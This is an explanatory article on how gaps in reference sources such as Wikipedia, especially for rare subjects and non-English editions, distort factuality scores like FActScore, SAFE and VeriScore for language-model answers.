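# Gaps in the reference sources used for factuality checking: rare subjects, specialist fields and languages other than English

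## How claims are checked against a source

Factuality evaluation measures how much of a language model's output is true. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can mix accurate statements with invented ones, which researchers call hallucinations, in the same fluent answer. To check a long answer, researchers usually split it into short statements and look each one up in a reference source, most often Wikipedia or web search results. The score is the share of statements that the source confirms.

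Such a score depends on the source as well as the model. No reference work is complete, and coverage tends to be weakest for little-known people, in specialist fields and in languages other than English. When a true statement is missing from the source, the check marks it as unsupported, and many scoring schemes count it as an error. A low score can therefore mean that the model invented claims, the source omitted facts, or both.

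### Extracting, retrieving and judging

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, call the procedure standard for long texts and trace it to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*. First, a language model rewrites the answer as a list of claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be checked alone. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a good claim must be one that evidence can show to be true or false, must follow from the original sentence with nothing added, and must name its subject instead of using a pronoun. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a claim that Taylor Hackford directed "the film", which fails the last requirement and can't be checked because it doesn't name the film.

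Long answers are checked claim by claim because they are rarely all true or all false. In ChatGPT's biographies, Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and 40% of sentences mixed supported with unsupported information. A single verdict on the whole text discards most of this detail, since a biography with two thirds of its claims supported and another with a tenth supported would both fail.

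Extraction is fairly faithful. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that one misstated the original answer and that the extractor had missed three others. But the same answer can produce several faithful lists. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues ran VeriScore, a later evaluator of the same general design, twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The number of claims in the denominator can therefore vary somewhat before any checking begins.

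The retriever then picks passages for each claim from the knowledge source, the body of text used to check the claims. This may be one Wikipedia page, all of Wikipedia, or whatever a search engine returns. Min and colleagues took a copy of English Wikipedia from April 2023, cut each page into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and retrieved five passages from the page of the person in question. SAFE, an evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses the web instead. As *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, a language model writes search queries for each claim and judges the claim by the results. Saeed and Razniewski fetch the subject's entire Wikipedia article, using only the subject's name as the query, so that the wording of the model's text cannot influence the choice of evidence.

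The judge, a language model or a person, then decides whether the passages support the claim. In the simplest automatic version, the judge receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge claims from ChatGPT's own biographies without any passages, the estimated score was 90.1%, against 58.3% from human fact-checkers. With retrieved passages, the estimate fell to 65.1%, much closer to the human score.

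Some judges have two labels, supported and not supported. Others divide the second into refuted, where the evidence contradicts the claim, and insufficient, where the evidence is not enough to decide. Saeed and Razniewski used three labels to check encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini had written from memory. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, the judge labelled 68.4% of claims supported, 30.5% insufficient and 1.2% refuted. A two-label judge would have labelled the last two groups not supported. The supported share is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims checked.

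### The FActScore definition

Min and colleagues gave this average a formal definition, which they named FActScore. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the model, $x$ a prompt, $y = \mathcal{M}_x$ the model's answer, $\mathcal{A}_y$ the list of claims in that answer, and $\mathcal{C}$ the knowledge source. Then

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{C} \text{ supports } a]$$

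$$\text{FActScore}(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[f(\mathcal{M}_x) \mid \mathcal{M}_x \text{ responds}\right]$$

The bracket in the first line equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise, so $f(y)$ is the share of claims in one answer that the source supports. The second line averages that share over the prompts that the model did not decline. Each answer has the same weight, whether it contains ten claims or forty.

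Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT for biographies of 183 people, and it declined 14.2% of the requests. With refusals included in the total, supported claims made up 50.0%, unsupported claims 27.5% and claims irrelevant to the person 8.3%. Dividing 50.0 by the 85.8% of requests that ChatGPT answered gives its published score of 58.3%. Excluding refusals raises the score, which would be 50.0% if each refusal counted as zero. Irrelevant claims lower it because they stay in the denominator. Completeness has no effect. Min and colleagues print a biography of Mary I of England that scores well although it omits how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

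The formula rests on three assumptions, and Min and colleagues report cases that strain them. The first is that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute. Pairs of fact-checkers who labelled the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on the model, and some of their disagreements had no obvious answer. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but according to the text, the metal detector, for which Fischer is known, had existed for some forty years before Fischer's patent. The second assumption is that every claim matters equally, so the title of a memoir counts as much as its author's profession. The third is that information in the source does not conflict or overlap, but the article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gives both 2008 and 2009 as the start of Fischer's term as ambassador to the Holy See. Min and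 colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there, and they warn against using the score where facts are open to debate or sources often disagree.

Min and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their definition. In their view, the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a particular source that its users consider reliable, so the formula counts only whether that source supports each claim. Two people with the same source can then check a claim without first agreeing on what is true. But this also means that the 58.3% figure depends on what English Wikipedia contains as well as on what ChatGPT wrote. Reading it as ChatGPT's accuracy requires assuming that Wikipedia contains nearly every true thing ChatGPT wrote about these people. Min and colleagues thought this assumption was roughly right for the important facts about a person, and they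 tested it on a small sample of claims about little-known people.

### One true claim and four ways to miss it

Hibo Wardere is a Somali-born campaigner in London against female genital mutilation (FGM). When ChatGPT was given the prompt "Tell me a bio of Hibo Wardere", one of the claims extracted from its answer was that she had published a memoir titled "Cut: One Woman's Fight Against FGM in Britain Today". The claim is true, and Simon & Schuster lists the book, published in 2016, on its website. Yet the claim was marked as not supported, and Min and colleagues report that Wikipedia did not mention the memoir. They found it in Google Books when they extended the search to the whole web.

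An automatic check against the same text would have gone the same way. The retriever would have picked five passages from Wardere's page, none of which could mention a book that the page omitted. The judge would have answered "False", and rightly so under its instructions. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims on average, so one such miss costs a biography nearly three percentage points. (Wardere's article does mention the memoir today, and a repeat of the check could return a different label.)

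A coverage gap exists when the knowledge source contains no evidence for a true claim. A true claim can also fail the check even if the evidence is in the source.

The retriever may miss evidence that is in the source. Had Wardere's page contained one line on the memoir, the retriever could still have chosen five other passages. Zhao and colleagues describe a real case in which SAFE rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of Gasalla's Wikipedia page support the claim, but SAFE's judge had only short snippets from a search engine, and none of them made the point plainly. Such failures seem to be common. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong decisions by an automatic judge and traced 70% of them to passages that held no direct evidence for or against the claim. These wrong decisions could include false claims accepted as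 well as true ones rejected.

Whether a miss is a retrieval failure or a coverage gap depends on what counts as the source. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty containing the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This fact is on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's. The miss is a coverage gap if the source is Flaherty's page, but a retrieval failure if the source is all of Wikipedia. Human fact-checkers can also miss evidence on another page. Min and colleagues' fact-checkers marked as unsupported a claim that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of *Românul*, which is on the page for *Românul* but not on Arbore's own.

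The passages may also be about someone else with the same name. If the retriever opened an article on a different Wardere, it would find no mention of the memoir, and the judge would reject the claim using evidence about the wrong person. Min and colleagues found this kind of confusion, between Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso, among the claims on which two fact-checkers disagreed. Shared names can also raise a score. If a model blends two people into one paragraph, each claim may be supported by a page about one of them, even though the paragraph as a whole describes no real person. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) proposes a variant for this case, D-FActScore, which groups the claims in a paragraph and checks the whole group against a single person.

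The judge may also misread the passages it receives. Min and colleagues found that in 17% of the 30 wrong decisions, the judge answered correctly when given only the right passage but incorrectly when given other passages as well. Zhao and colleagues report an example with SAFE, which rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* had received four Academy Award nominations. The search results repeated a line about 75 wins and 50 nominations, a total for awards of every kind, and the judge took 50 as the number of Academy Award nominations.

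All four failures lower the score by the same amount, and a "not supported" verdict alone does not show which one occurred. Only the missing memoir is a coverage gap. The other three are checking errors, which a better retriever or judge can reduce. Neither would help with the memoir, because even a perfect checker must, by definition, return "not supported" when the source omits the book.

A close match between automatic and human scores is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may appear. Min and colleagues' best automatic estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores, but that figure compares averages, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out. The human fact-checkers also worked from Wikipedia, so the two scores can agree perfectly while both count the same true claims as unsupported.

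### What the scores are for

Developers and researchers use these scores mainly to compare models. Min and colleagues ranked twelve models, along with human-written biographies, on 6,500 texts that would have cost about $26,000 to check by hand. Companies also track hallucination from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* compares its GPT-5 models with the older o3 and GPT-4o on FActScore and on LongFact, a collection of prompts that call for long factual answers.

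More recently, these checks have also been used to train models. In one baseline in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model wrote eight answers to each prompt, VeriScore rated them, and the researchers trained the model further on the highest-rated one. Another baseline used VeriScore directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rated outputs more likely. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) note that existing evaluators are too slow to supply such rewards in real time, and they designed a new reward for this purpose.

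Amatya and colleagues point out that VeriScore gives a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one. If that label feeds a reward, training would discourage a true sentence about Wardere's memoir as strongly as an invented one. The model could then learn to avoid true claims that the source doesn't cover, an effect that coverage gaps don't have in a ranking.

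## Choosing the source: what it covers and what widening it changes

Whether a checker rejects a true sentence, like the one about Wardere's memoir, depends first on what the source contains. Evaluators can measure this before a model generates any text, by checking whether the subject has a page and whether that page states the fact in the language of the text being checked. They also need a list of subjects and facts from outside the source. Researchers often use Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. It stores facts as separate entries, such as a river's length or a person's date of birth, and links each subject to the Wikipedia editions that have an article on it.

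### Measuring coverage before scoring

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, counted Wikipedia pages for rivers, natural disasters and car models. Wikidata lists 426,449 rivers. English Wikipedia has a page on 40,914 of them, or 9.6%, and only 17,783 have a page that is not a stub, the label editors give to articles they consider too short and incomplete. Coverage is much higher for disasters and car models. More than half of those in Wikidata have an English page, and about half have one that is not a stub.

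The low figure for rivers partly reflects how Wikidata grew. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that many of its rivers came from a bulk import of an outside database or gazetteer, and few users will ever ask a chatbot about most of them. A coverage rate depends on the list used to calculate it, so the list should match the subjects the test is meant to represent.

Coverage also varies by region and gender. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) matched Wikidata's statements to the text of 316 Wikipedia editions, using copies from November 2025. Of the matched facts about subjects with map coordinates, 52% were about subjects in Europe and North America, 8% in South Asia, which has about a quarter of the world's people, and 5% in sub-Saharan Africa. Among people whose gender Wikidata records, 77% were men and 22% were women.

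Such averages are a poor guide to any particular group. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study of biology professors in which the usual gap reversed in 2022, so that women are now more likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography. Someone testing a model on biologists would be wrong to assume that Wikipedia is less likely to cover women.

A page on a subject may omit the fact being checked. For each statement whose subject had a page in a given language, Shen and colleagues used software to search that page for the fact. On average, the software found 79% of the facts in the 71 editions with at least 100,000 articles, 58% in the 94 editions with 10,000 to 100,000 articles, and 36% in the 151 smaller editions.

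These yields understate what the pages contain. Human annotators read the pages for 500 of the failures and found the fact in 24% of cases, most often in a phrasing the software had not recognised. They found it in 36% of failures from small editions and 17% of those from large ones. Counting these missed facts raises the yield to roughly 82% for large editions and 53% for small ones, which narrows the gap from 43 percentage points to about 29.

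The yields also err in the other direction, by overstating the share of all true facts about a subject that the pages contain. Wikidata lacks many true facts, and the calculation omits any that Wikipedia lacks too.

Multiplying the first two measurements gives a rough forecast:

$$\text{share of facts covered} = \text{share of subjects with a page} \times \text{share of facts on the page}$$

If English river pages were as full as an average page in a large edition, Wikipedia would cover 0.096 × 0.79, or just under 8%, of the facts about a river picked at random from Wikidata. The true figure is probably lower, because more than half of the river pages are stubs. But a model's claims tend to be about well-documented rivers and facts, so a checker would normally confirm more than 8% of them.

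Coverage also varies by language. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) counted more than 66 million articles in 342 languages in December 2025, about 7 million of them in English. The second-largest edition is in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. It had 6.1 million articles at the start of 2025 but has relatively few active users, because a program called Lsjbot creates its pages, as it does many in Swedish. Article counts can therefore overstate an edition's coverage. Even so, the 71 largest editions hold 84% of the passages that Shen and colleagues matched, and the 151 smallest hold 3%.

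An edition can also have many pages with little in them. Braslavski and colleagues counted 11,204 rivers with a Chinese page, but only 2,984 of those pages were more than stubs. An evaluator who checked only whether a page exists would overestimate Chinese coverage of these rivers almost fourfold.

### Rivers, disasters and cars

Braslavski and colleagues then tested how the amount of text changes a score. Their dataset, RiDiC, contains 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They ranked the subjects by views of their English pages in 2024 and divided each class into three tiers with equal total views. Views are so concentrated that the top tier for rivers has only 81 members, including the Rio Grande and the Yangtze. The bottom tier includes the River Yare in England and the Pequonnock River in Connecticut.

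OpenAI's GPT-5 and two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each wrote about every subject. Each answer yielded about 25 to 30 claims. A modified version of the FActScore software retrieved five paragraphs for each claim, and another small Llama model judged whether at least one paragraph supported it.

The researchers scored the same answers against three sets of source pages. They began with the subject's own Wikipedia page, then added the top ten results of a Wikipedia search for the page's title. For rare subjects, they also tried adding the pages that link to the subject's page, since that page is often short.

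For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall and localized flooding and never reached hurricane strength. The judge rejected all three claims when it had only the storm's own page. It accepted the rainfall and the flooding when given search results, but accepted that Edouard had never become a hurricane only when given the linking pages.

The table gives the supported share of the English answers. In each cell, the first number is the score with the subject's own page and the second is the score with search results added.

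| Subjects | GPT-5 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, popular | 0.74 → 0.66 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.57 |
| Rivers, middle | 0.63 → 0.60 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.45 → 0.45 |
| Rivers, rare | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.31 |
| Disasters, popular | 0.88 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.70 | 0.74 → 0.67 |
| Disasters, middle | 0.85 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.70 → 0.61 |
| Disasters, rare | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
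| Cars, popular | 0.77 → 0.67 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Cars, middle | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.49 → 0.46 |
| Cars, rare | 0.63 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.35 | 0.35 → 0.36 |

More text lowered the score in all nine cases for popular subjects but raised it in seven of nine for rare subjects. The two exceptions were GPT-5 on disasters and cars. For rare subjects, scores from adding linking pages and from adding search results never differed by more than 0.04.

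The losses among popular subjects must come from retrieval or judging, because the answers stayed the same and the wider source still included the original page. The judge is given only five paragraphs, and a paragraph from another page can displace the one that states the fact. Some claims no longer marked as supported may be false ones that the judge had wrongly accepted before, and some of the gains among rare subjects may be new mistakes. Without human labels for these answers, nobody can tell how many of the changes are errors.

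The choice of source text also changes how much popularity appears to affect scores. When the source was only each river's own page, GPT-5 scored 0.24 higher on popular rivers than on rare ones. With search results, the difference was 0.13. It shrank by a similar proportion for disasters and cars. The gap in own-page scores is therefore not a reliable measure of how much less GPT-5 knows about rare subjects, because it depends heavily on the source.

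### A check that needs no page

Braslavski and colleagues used software to extract river lengths from models' answers and compared them with the lengths in Wikidata. This comparison tests the models' accuracy regardless of how much a river's Wikipedia page contains, and it measures the size of the error instead of giving a yes or no.

Llama's average error in river length rose from about 7% for popular rivers to 63% for rare ones, and Qwen's rose from about 3% to 80%. These two small models are clearly less accurate on rare rivers, so their low scores cannot be due to missing text alone. GPT-5's error rose only from 10% to 17%, with a low of 4% in the middle tier, which is much weaker evidence of a decline in accuracy. GPT-5 also gave lengths for fewer rare rivers, 420 compared with about 500 for each of the other models, so its average may exclude some lengths it would have got wrong.

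Databases can also be wrong. In September 2025, Wikipedia gave the length of the Chicago River as 156 miles, while Wikidata gave 1.6. The test would have scored a model's correct answer of 156 as an error of 9,650%. One such entry among several hundred rivers is enough to distort the average error, so evaluators who use Wikidata this way should inspect the largest errors by hand.

### The same test in Chinese

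The Chinese test covered only the 1,838 subjects with a Chinese Wikipedia page. With each subject's own page as the source, GPT-5's overall score was 0.38 for rivers, 0.40 for disasters and 0.42 for cars, compared with 0.55, 0.66 and 0.67 in English. Adding search results cut the Chinese scores to 0.20, 0.18 and 0.30. Scores for rare subjects also fell, for all three models and in all three classes, although these subjects have the most to gain from extra text. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that the software ranks Chinese evidence poorly and puts misleading passages near the top.

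They also tested the checker on its own. They took claims that human fact-checkers had already labelled in English, translated the claims and the supporting pages into Chinese, and ran the check again. The checker's score was 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from the human labels. Missing information in the Chinese pages cannot explain this gap, because the translated pages contained the same information as the English ones. At least part of the low Chinese scores therefore comes from the checker or the translation, and a larger Chinese source would not fix that part.

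### Subjects that never enter the test

RiDiC's rare subjects are not very rare. Before sampling, Braslavski and colleagues removed every subject whose English page was a stub or had fewer than 200 characters, because they would have had nothing to check the answers against. All 1,000 rivers came from the 17,783 with a fuller page, about 4% of those in Wikidata. GPT-5's score of 0.50 on rare rivers therefore applies only to rivers like the Yare that have such a page, not to the other 96%.

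Dropping these subjects is reasonable, because a checker with an empty page would reject almost everything, and the score would not measure the model's accuracy. But readers then see a published score for "rare" subjects with no sign that the rarest are missing. Each added requirement increases the effect. In the Chinese test, requiring a Chinese page removed 605 of the 1,000 cars but only 280 of the 1,000 rivers, so the Chinese and English totals cover different sets of subjects.

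Shen and colleagues applied a similar filter to FactNet's fact-checking benchmark, keeping a claim only if they had matched text for it in the target language. Given their yields, this removes a far larger share of facts in small languages than in large ones, and the facts that remain are the easiest to find. A model could therefore do equally well in two languages on such a test even if one of them lacked most of the evidence needed to answer users' questions.

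If researchers reported next to the score how many subjects they started with and how many they removed for lack of a usable page, readers could see what share of the subjects the score covers. Braslavski and colleagues publish both numbers, so we know that their river scores apply to 4% of the list.

### From one page to the open web

When a single page covers too little, evaluators can search all of Wikipedia, a chosen list of websites or the whole web. The best direct comparison comes from Zhao and colleagues, who had three people with full internet access check 786 claims from biographies. The researchers took the majority verdict as correct and compared three automatic checkers against it.

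FActScore, which used one Wikipedia page, agreed with the human raters on 70% of the claims. Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to facts missing from the page.

SAFE searches the web through Google. A language model first rewrites each claim to name its subject, then discards claims irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query, for five rounds by default, before giving a verdict. SAFE agreed with the raters on 84% of the claims.

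Zhao and colleagues' checker, BAFE, compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only for claims the page does not support. It agreed with the raters on 89% of claims.

| Checker | Source | Agreement | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | Google Search | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | Wikipedia page, then Google | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

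The breadth of the source alone does not explain these results, since SAFE searches the web five times per claim and BAFE at most once. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same pages, and that extra results could distract the judge. Search snippets also lack the context of a full encyclopedia article. To check 6,500 texts, as many as in Min and colleagues' test, SAFE would cost about $3,200 and take 130 days if it processed them one at a time. BAFE would cost about $440 and take 32 days.

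The agreement figures do not show whether a checker errs by rejecting true claims or by accepting false ones. If 90% of the claims in a set are true, a checker that accepts everything will agree with the raters on 90%. The raters relied on the internet, so they would have missed any true claim that the web does not document. The claims came from English biographies, so the ranking may not hold for claims in, say, Bengali or Arabic.

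SAFE uses the whole web as its source, but its label "not supported" still means only that the search results did not confirm the claim. The true claim about Antonio Gasalla's plays received this label. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024), which builds a checker on SAFE's design, gives the same caution about verdicts based on Wikipedia.

Huang and Chen also report results that seem to suggest web search is unnecessary. To save money, they replaced Google in SAFE's procedure with a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia, split into 33 million passages. In preliminary experiments, their counts of supported claims per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. They concluded that the change had very little impact.

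A correlation cannot establish that. If Wikipedia lacked evidence for exactly five true claims in every answer, the count of unsupported claims would be five too high each time but would still correlate perfectly with SAFE's count. The counts also do not show whether the two checkers rejected the same claims. The correlation is weaker for unsupported claims, where coverage gaps would appear. At 0.82, it leaves about a third of the variation in one count unexplained by the other.

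Huang and Chen's result is also consistent with Zhao and colleagues', who compared the web with a single page. Huang and Chen compared it with all of Wikipedia, which can supply the film's page as well as the actor's. Their prompts also cover 38 broad topics, many of them probably well documented. The finding gives some reason to think that all of Wikipedia can replace Google for ranking answers on such topics, but little reason to trust the level of the score or to make the same substitution for minor rivers.

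The distinction matters because Huang and Chen used Wikipedia-based verdicts to train models. Their method counts a sentence as a good example only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it, so one true detail that Wikipedia omits makes the whole sentence a bad example.

In part of *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski used a chosen list of websites, which is a middle option between Wikipedia and the open web. Such a list lets evaluators exclude unreliable sites, but someone has to select suitable ones for each field and language.

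### Checking from the judge's memory

The remaining option is to use no external text and rely on what the judge learned in training. Such a judge doesn't need the subject to have a page, costs less and cannot retrieve the wrong passage. The main danger is that it may have learned the same errors as the model it checks. ChatGPT, for example, scored its own biographies too generously when it had no passages to check them against.

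Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, tested fact-checking with and without search on nine sets of claims from people and various models. They measured how often a method rated a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would score 50%. Three small models averaged 72.0% when they judged each claim without search, and 77.5% when they were given five Google snippets per claim. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 84.0% without search.

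The researchers also built INTRA, which reads the numerical signals in a model's middle layers as it processes the claim, rather than asking the model for an opinion. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples turns these signals into a score. INTRA averaged 73.3% across the three models. On Llama 3.1 it matched the version with search, at 77.7%, in about a twentieth of the computing time.

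INTRA did better than the alternatives without search in every popularity group, including the rarest subjects. Methods that treat an improbable sentence as a likely falsehood failed on the rarest subjects, presumably because models also assign low probability to true statements about obscure people. However, INTRA had an advantage because its training examples came from the same dataset as the test, although with different subjects and questions.

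Other languages were much harder. When asked for an opinion, the models refused or gave something like a refusal for up to 58% of non-English claims. In the five languages with enough data to analyse, the best method for each scored between 59% (Portuguese) and 71% (Romanian). Guessing would score 50%.

Part of this evidence depends on the sources the method is meant to replace. For one of the two datasets on rare subjects, Vazhentsev and colleagues used a checker similar to FActScore to produce the labels they treated as correct. If that checker rejected a true claim because its source lacked the fact, a judge that remembered the fact and accepted the claim would be marked wrong. The results therefore cannot show how well memory fills coverage gaps. Measuring that would require claims about rare subjects that people have verified in books, archives or specialist databases.

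A model's memory also has gaps, probably in much the same places as Wikipedia's, since models learn from written text. For now, memory seems more useful as a cheap filter than as the final check. If the source doesn't confirm a claim and a strong model rates it false, the claim is suspect. If the model rates the unconfirmed claim true, a person should check it.

### The costs of a wider source

Every added source gives a true claim another chance of confirmation, but it gives a false claim another chance too. BAFE's two stages make this easy to calculate. Let $c_1$ be the share of true claims that the first source confirms and $f_1$ the share of false claims that it wrongly accepts. Let $c_2$ and $f_2$ be the same shares for the second source, among the claims that the first one rejected. Then the final shares are

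$$c = c_1 + (1 - c_1)\,c_2 \qquad f = f_1 + (1 - f_1)\,f_2$$

Adding a web search for claims the page doesn't confirm can't lower the share of true claims confirmed or the share of false claims accepted. Suppose, using invented but plausible values, that the page confirms 60% of true claims and accepts 3% of false ones, and that the web search then confirms 70% of the remaining true claims and accepts 10% of the remaining false ones. Together they confirm 88% of true claims and accept about 13% of false ones.

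Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how accurate the text is. If 80% of its claims are true, about 8% of the newly accepted claims are false. If only 20% are true, as might happen when a weak model writes about an obscure person, 58% of the newly accepted claims are false. Widening the source is therefore riskiest for rare subjects, where it is also most needed. An evaluator should check separate samples of the newly accepted claims by hand for rare and popular subjects.

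A false claim can gain support when its subject shares a name with something else. English Wikipedia has pages for eight rivers called the Colorado River. Among the rivers with an English page, Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 names that are not unique once the clarifying words in brackets are removed. Forecasters also reuse most Atlantic storm names every six years. The extracted claim that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall doesn't include a year, so a page on a different Edouard could support it.

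*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* measures the effect for people who share a name. Models wrote biographies from retrieved passages for 500 names collected from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. When asked about Dick Hanley, a Llama model combined the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of an American football figure, as if they were one man. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the paragraph scored 100%.

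D-FActScore checks such claims as a group against one person's page. When human annotators applied it, models that mixed people up scored 8% to 16% lower. The score for a biography that combined three men named John Hemming fell from 100% to 71%.

The remedy narrows the source again, so facts that appear only on other pages, such as the director of an actor's film, go unconfirmed. Adding pages that link to the subject is a compromise, because the editor who made the link has already chosen which Colorado River, for example, is meant. In RiDiC, these pages gave much the same scores as search results, with less risk of confusing one river with another. They are probably the best pages to add first for rare subjects that have a page of their own.

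More sources also bring more errors and contradictions. Even within Wikidata and Wikipedia, Shen and colleagues' software flagged 2.7% of facts as possibly conflicting with another. Annotators examined 500 of the flagged conflicts and judged 74% to be real, such as two incompatible birth dates for one person. A checker that looks for any supporting passage would accept both dates. The web has no common editorial standard, and such a checker would give a careless copy of an old article the same weight as a university's website.

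Two sources that agree may not be independent either. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some of Wikipedia's fact boxes take their contents from Wikidata, so an error in Wikidata can appear in both. Text written by language models could cause a similar problem on the web. If a model invents an award for a minor novelist and someone publishes the text, a checker that searches the web may later find the page and label the same invention as supported. The risk should be greatest for obscure subjects, where a single page can make up most of the search results. None of these comparisons of web search with Wikipedia measured how often this happens. Evaluators can reduce the risk by accepting only pages published before the model's release, although earlier models may have written some of those.

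## How "unsupported" comes to count as "false"

Any reference source, however broad, will lack evidence for some true claims. Evaluators must still label those claims and decide whether the label counts for the model, against it or not at all. Some count it against the model even after carefully distinguishing claims the source lacks evidence for from claims it contradicts.

### Closed and open worlds

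In database research, the closed-world assumption treats any statement missing from a source as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small database that lists only Polish citizenship for Marie Curie. If a user asks whether Curie was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown".

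The closed-world answer happens to be right here. But the example database also omits Curie's French and Russian citizenships and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so all three would count as false under the same assumption. Under the open-world assumption, by contrast, the database can never justify a "no", because it holds only positive statements.

The better assumption depends on how complete the records are. Razniewski and colleagues consider the closed world reasonable for a company's list of employees or the membership of a major sports league. The closed-world assumption can also suit one part of a source and not another. If a database is known to hold every winner of the physics Nobel, a claim that someone else won is false. The same database may list hardly any of the winners' publications, so a paper's absence from it is almost no evidence that the paper doesn't exist.

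Wikipedia is uneven in the same way. Min and colleagues sorted 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web. A single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the researchers found an error only after reading the whole page, often because the page lacked a fact it should have mentioned if true. One of the seven was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), which neither Faye's page nor the film's page mentions. Film pages usually list the main cast, so the omission is fairly good evidence against the claim, although both pages could omit a small uncredited part. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. An encyclopedia can easily leave out a donation, so that omission is much weaker evidence, yet both claims received the same label.

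### What happens to the third label

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a collection of 185,445 claims for testing fact-checking software. Annotators wrote the claims by rewording or altering facts from Wikipedia, and labelled each one supported, refuted or "NotEnoughInfo". The guidelines are strict about refutation. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships, so the correct label is NotEnoughInfo.

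FEVER's final score keeps "not enough info" as a separate label because the score measures the checker's accuracy. Each of the three labels applies to a third of the test claims, and a checker that answers "refuted" when Wikipedia doesn't have enough information to decide gets the claim wrong.

Other researchers dropped this distinction when they reused the data. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for detecting whether a text agrees with its source, treats FEVER's supported claims as consistent and all the others as inconsistent. This is defensible if "consistent" means only that the source supports the claim, but it puts "Shakira is Canadian" in the same class as claims that Wikipedia contradicts.

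FActScore grades the text rather than the checker. Min and colleagues use a single label, "not supported", for both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims for which it contains no evidence.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) began with three labels. A claim is supported if the search results back every part of it, contradicted if they contradict at least one part, and inconclusive if they leave some part open or conflict with one another. Three annotators labelled 320 claims by these rules and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged them with the inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category for all later experiments. In the annotated sample, the search results had not settled 94% of the claims in that category.

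VeriScore's formula then counts only supported claims. Let $n$ be the number of claims in an answer, $S$ the number supported, and $K$ the median number of claims in answers to that type of prompt. The score combines precision, $S/n$, with a measure of completeness, $S/K$, which it caps at 1. It takes their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. As long as $S$ is no larger than $K$, the result simplifies to

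$$\frac{2S}{n+K}$$

If $n$ and $K$ are both 20, each unsupported claim costs the answer five percentage points.

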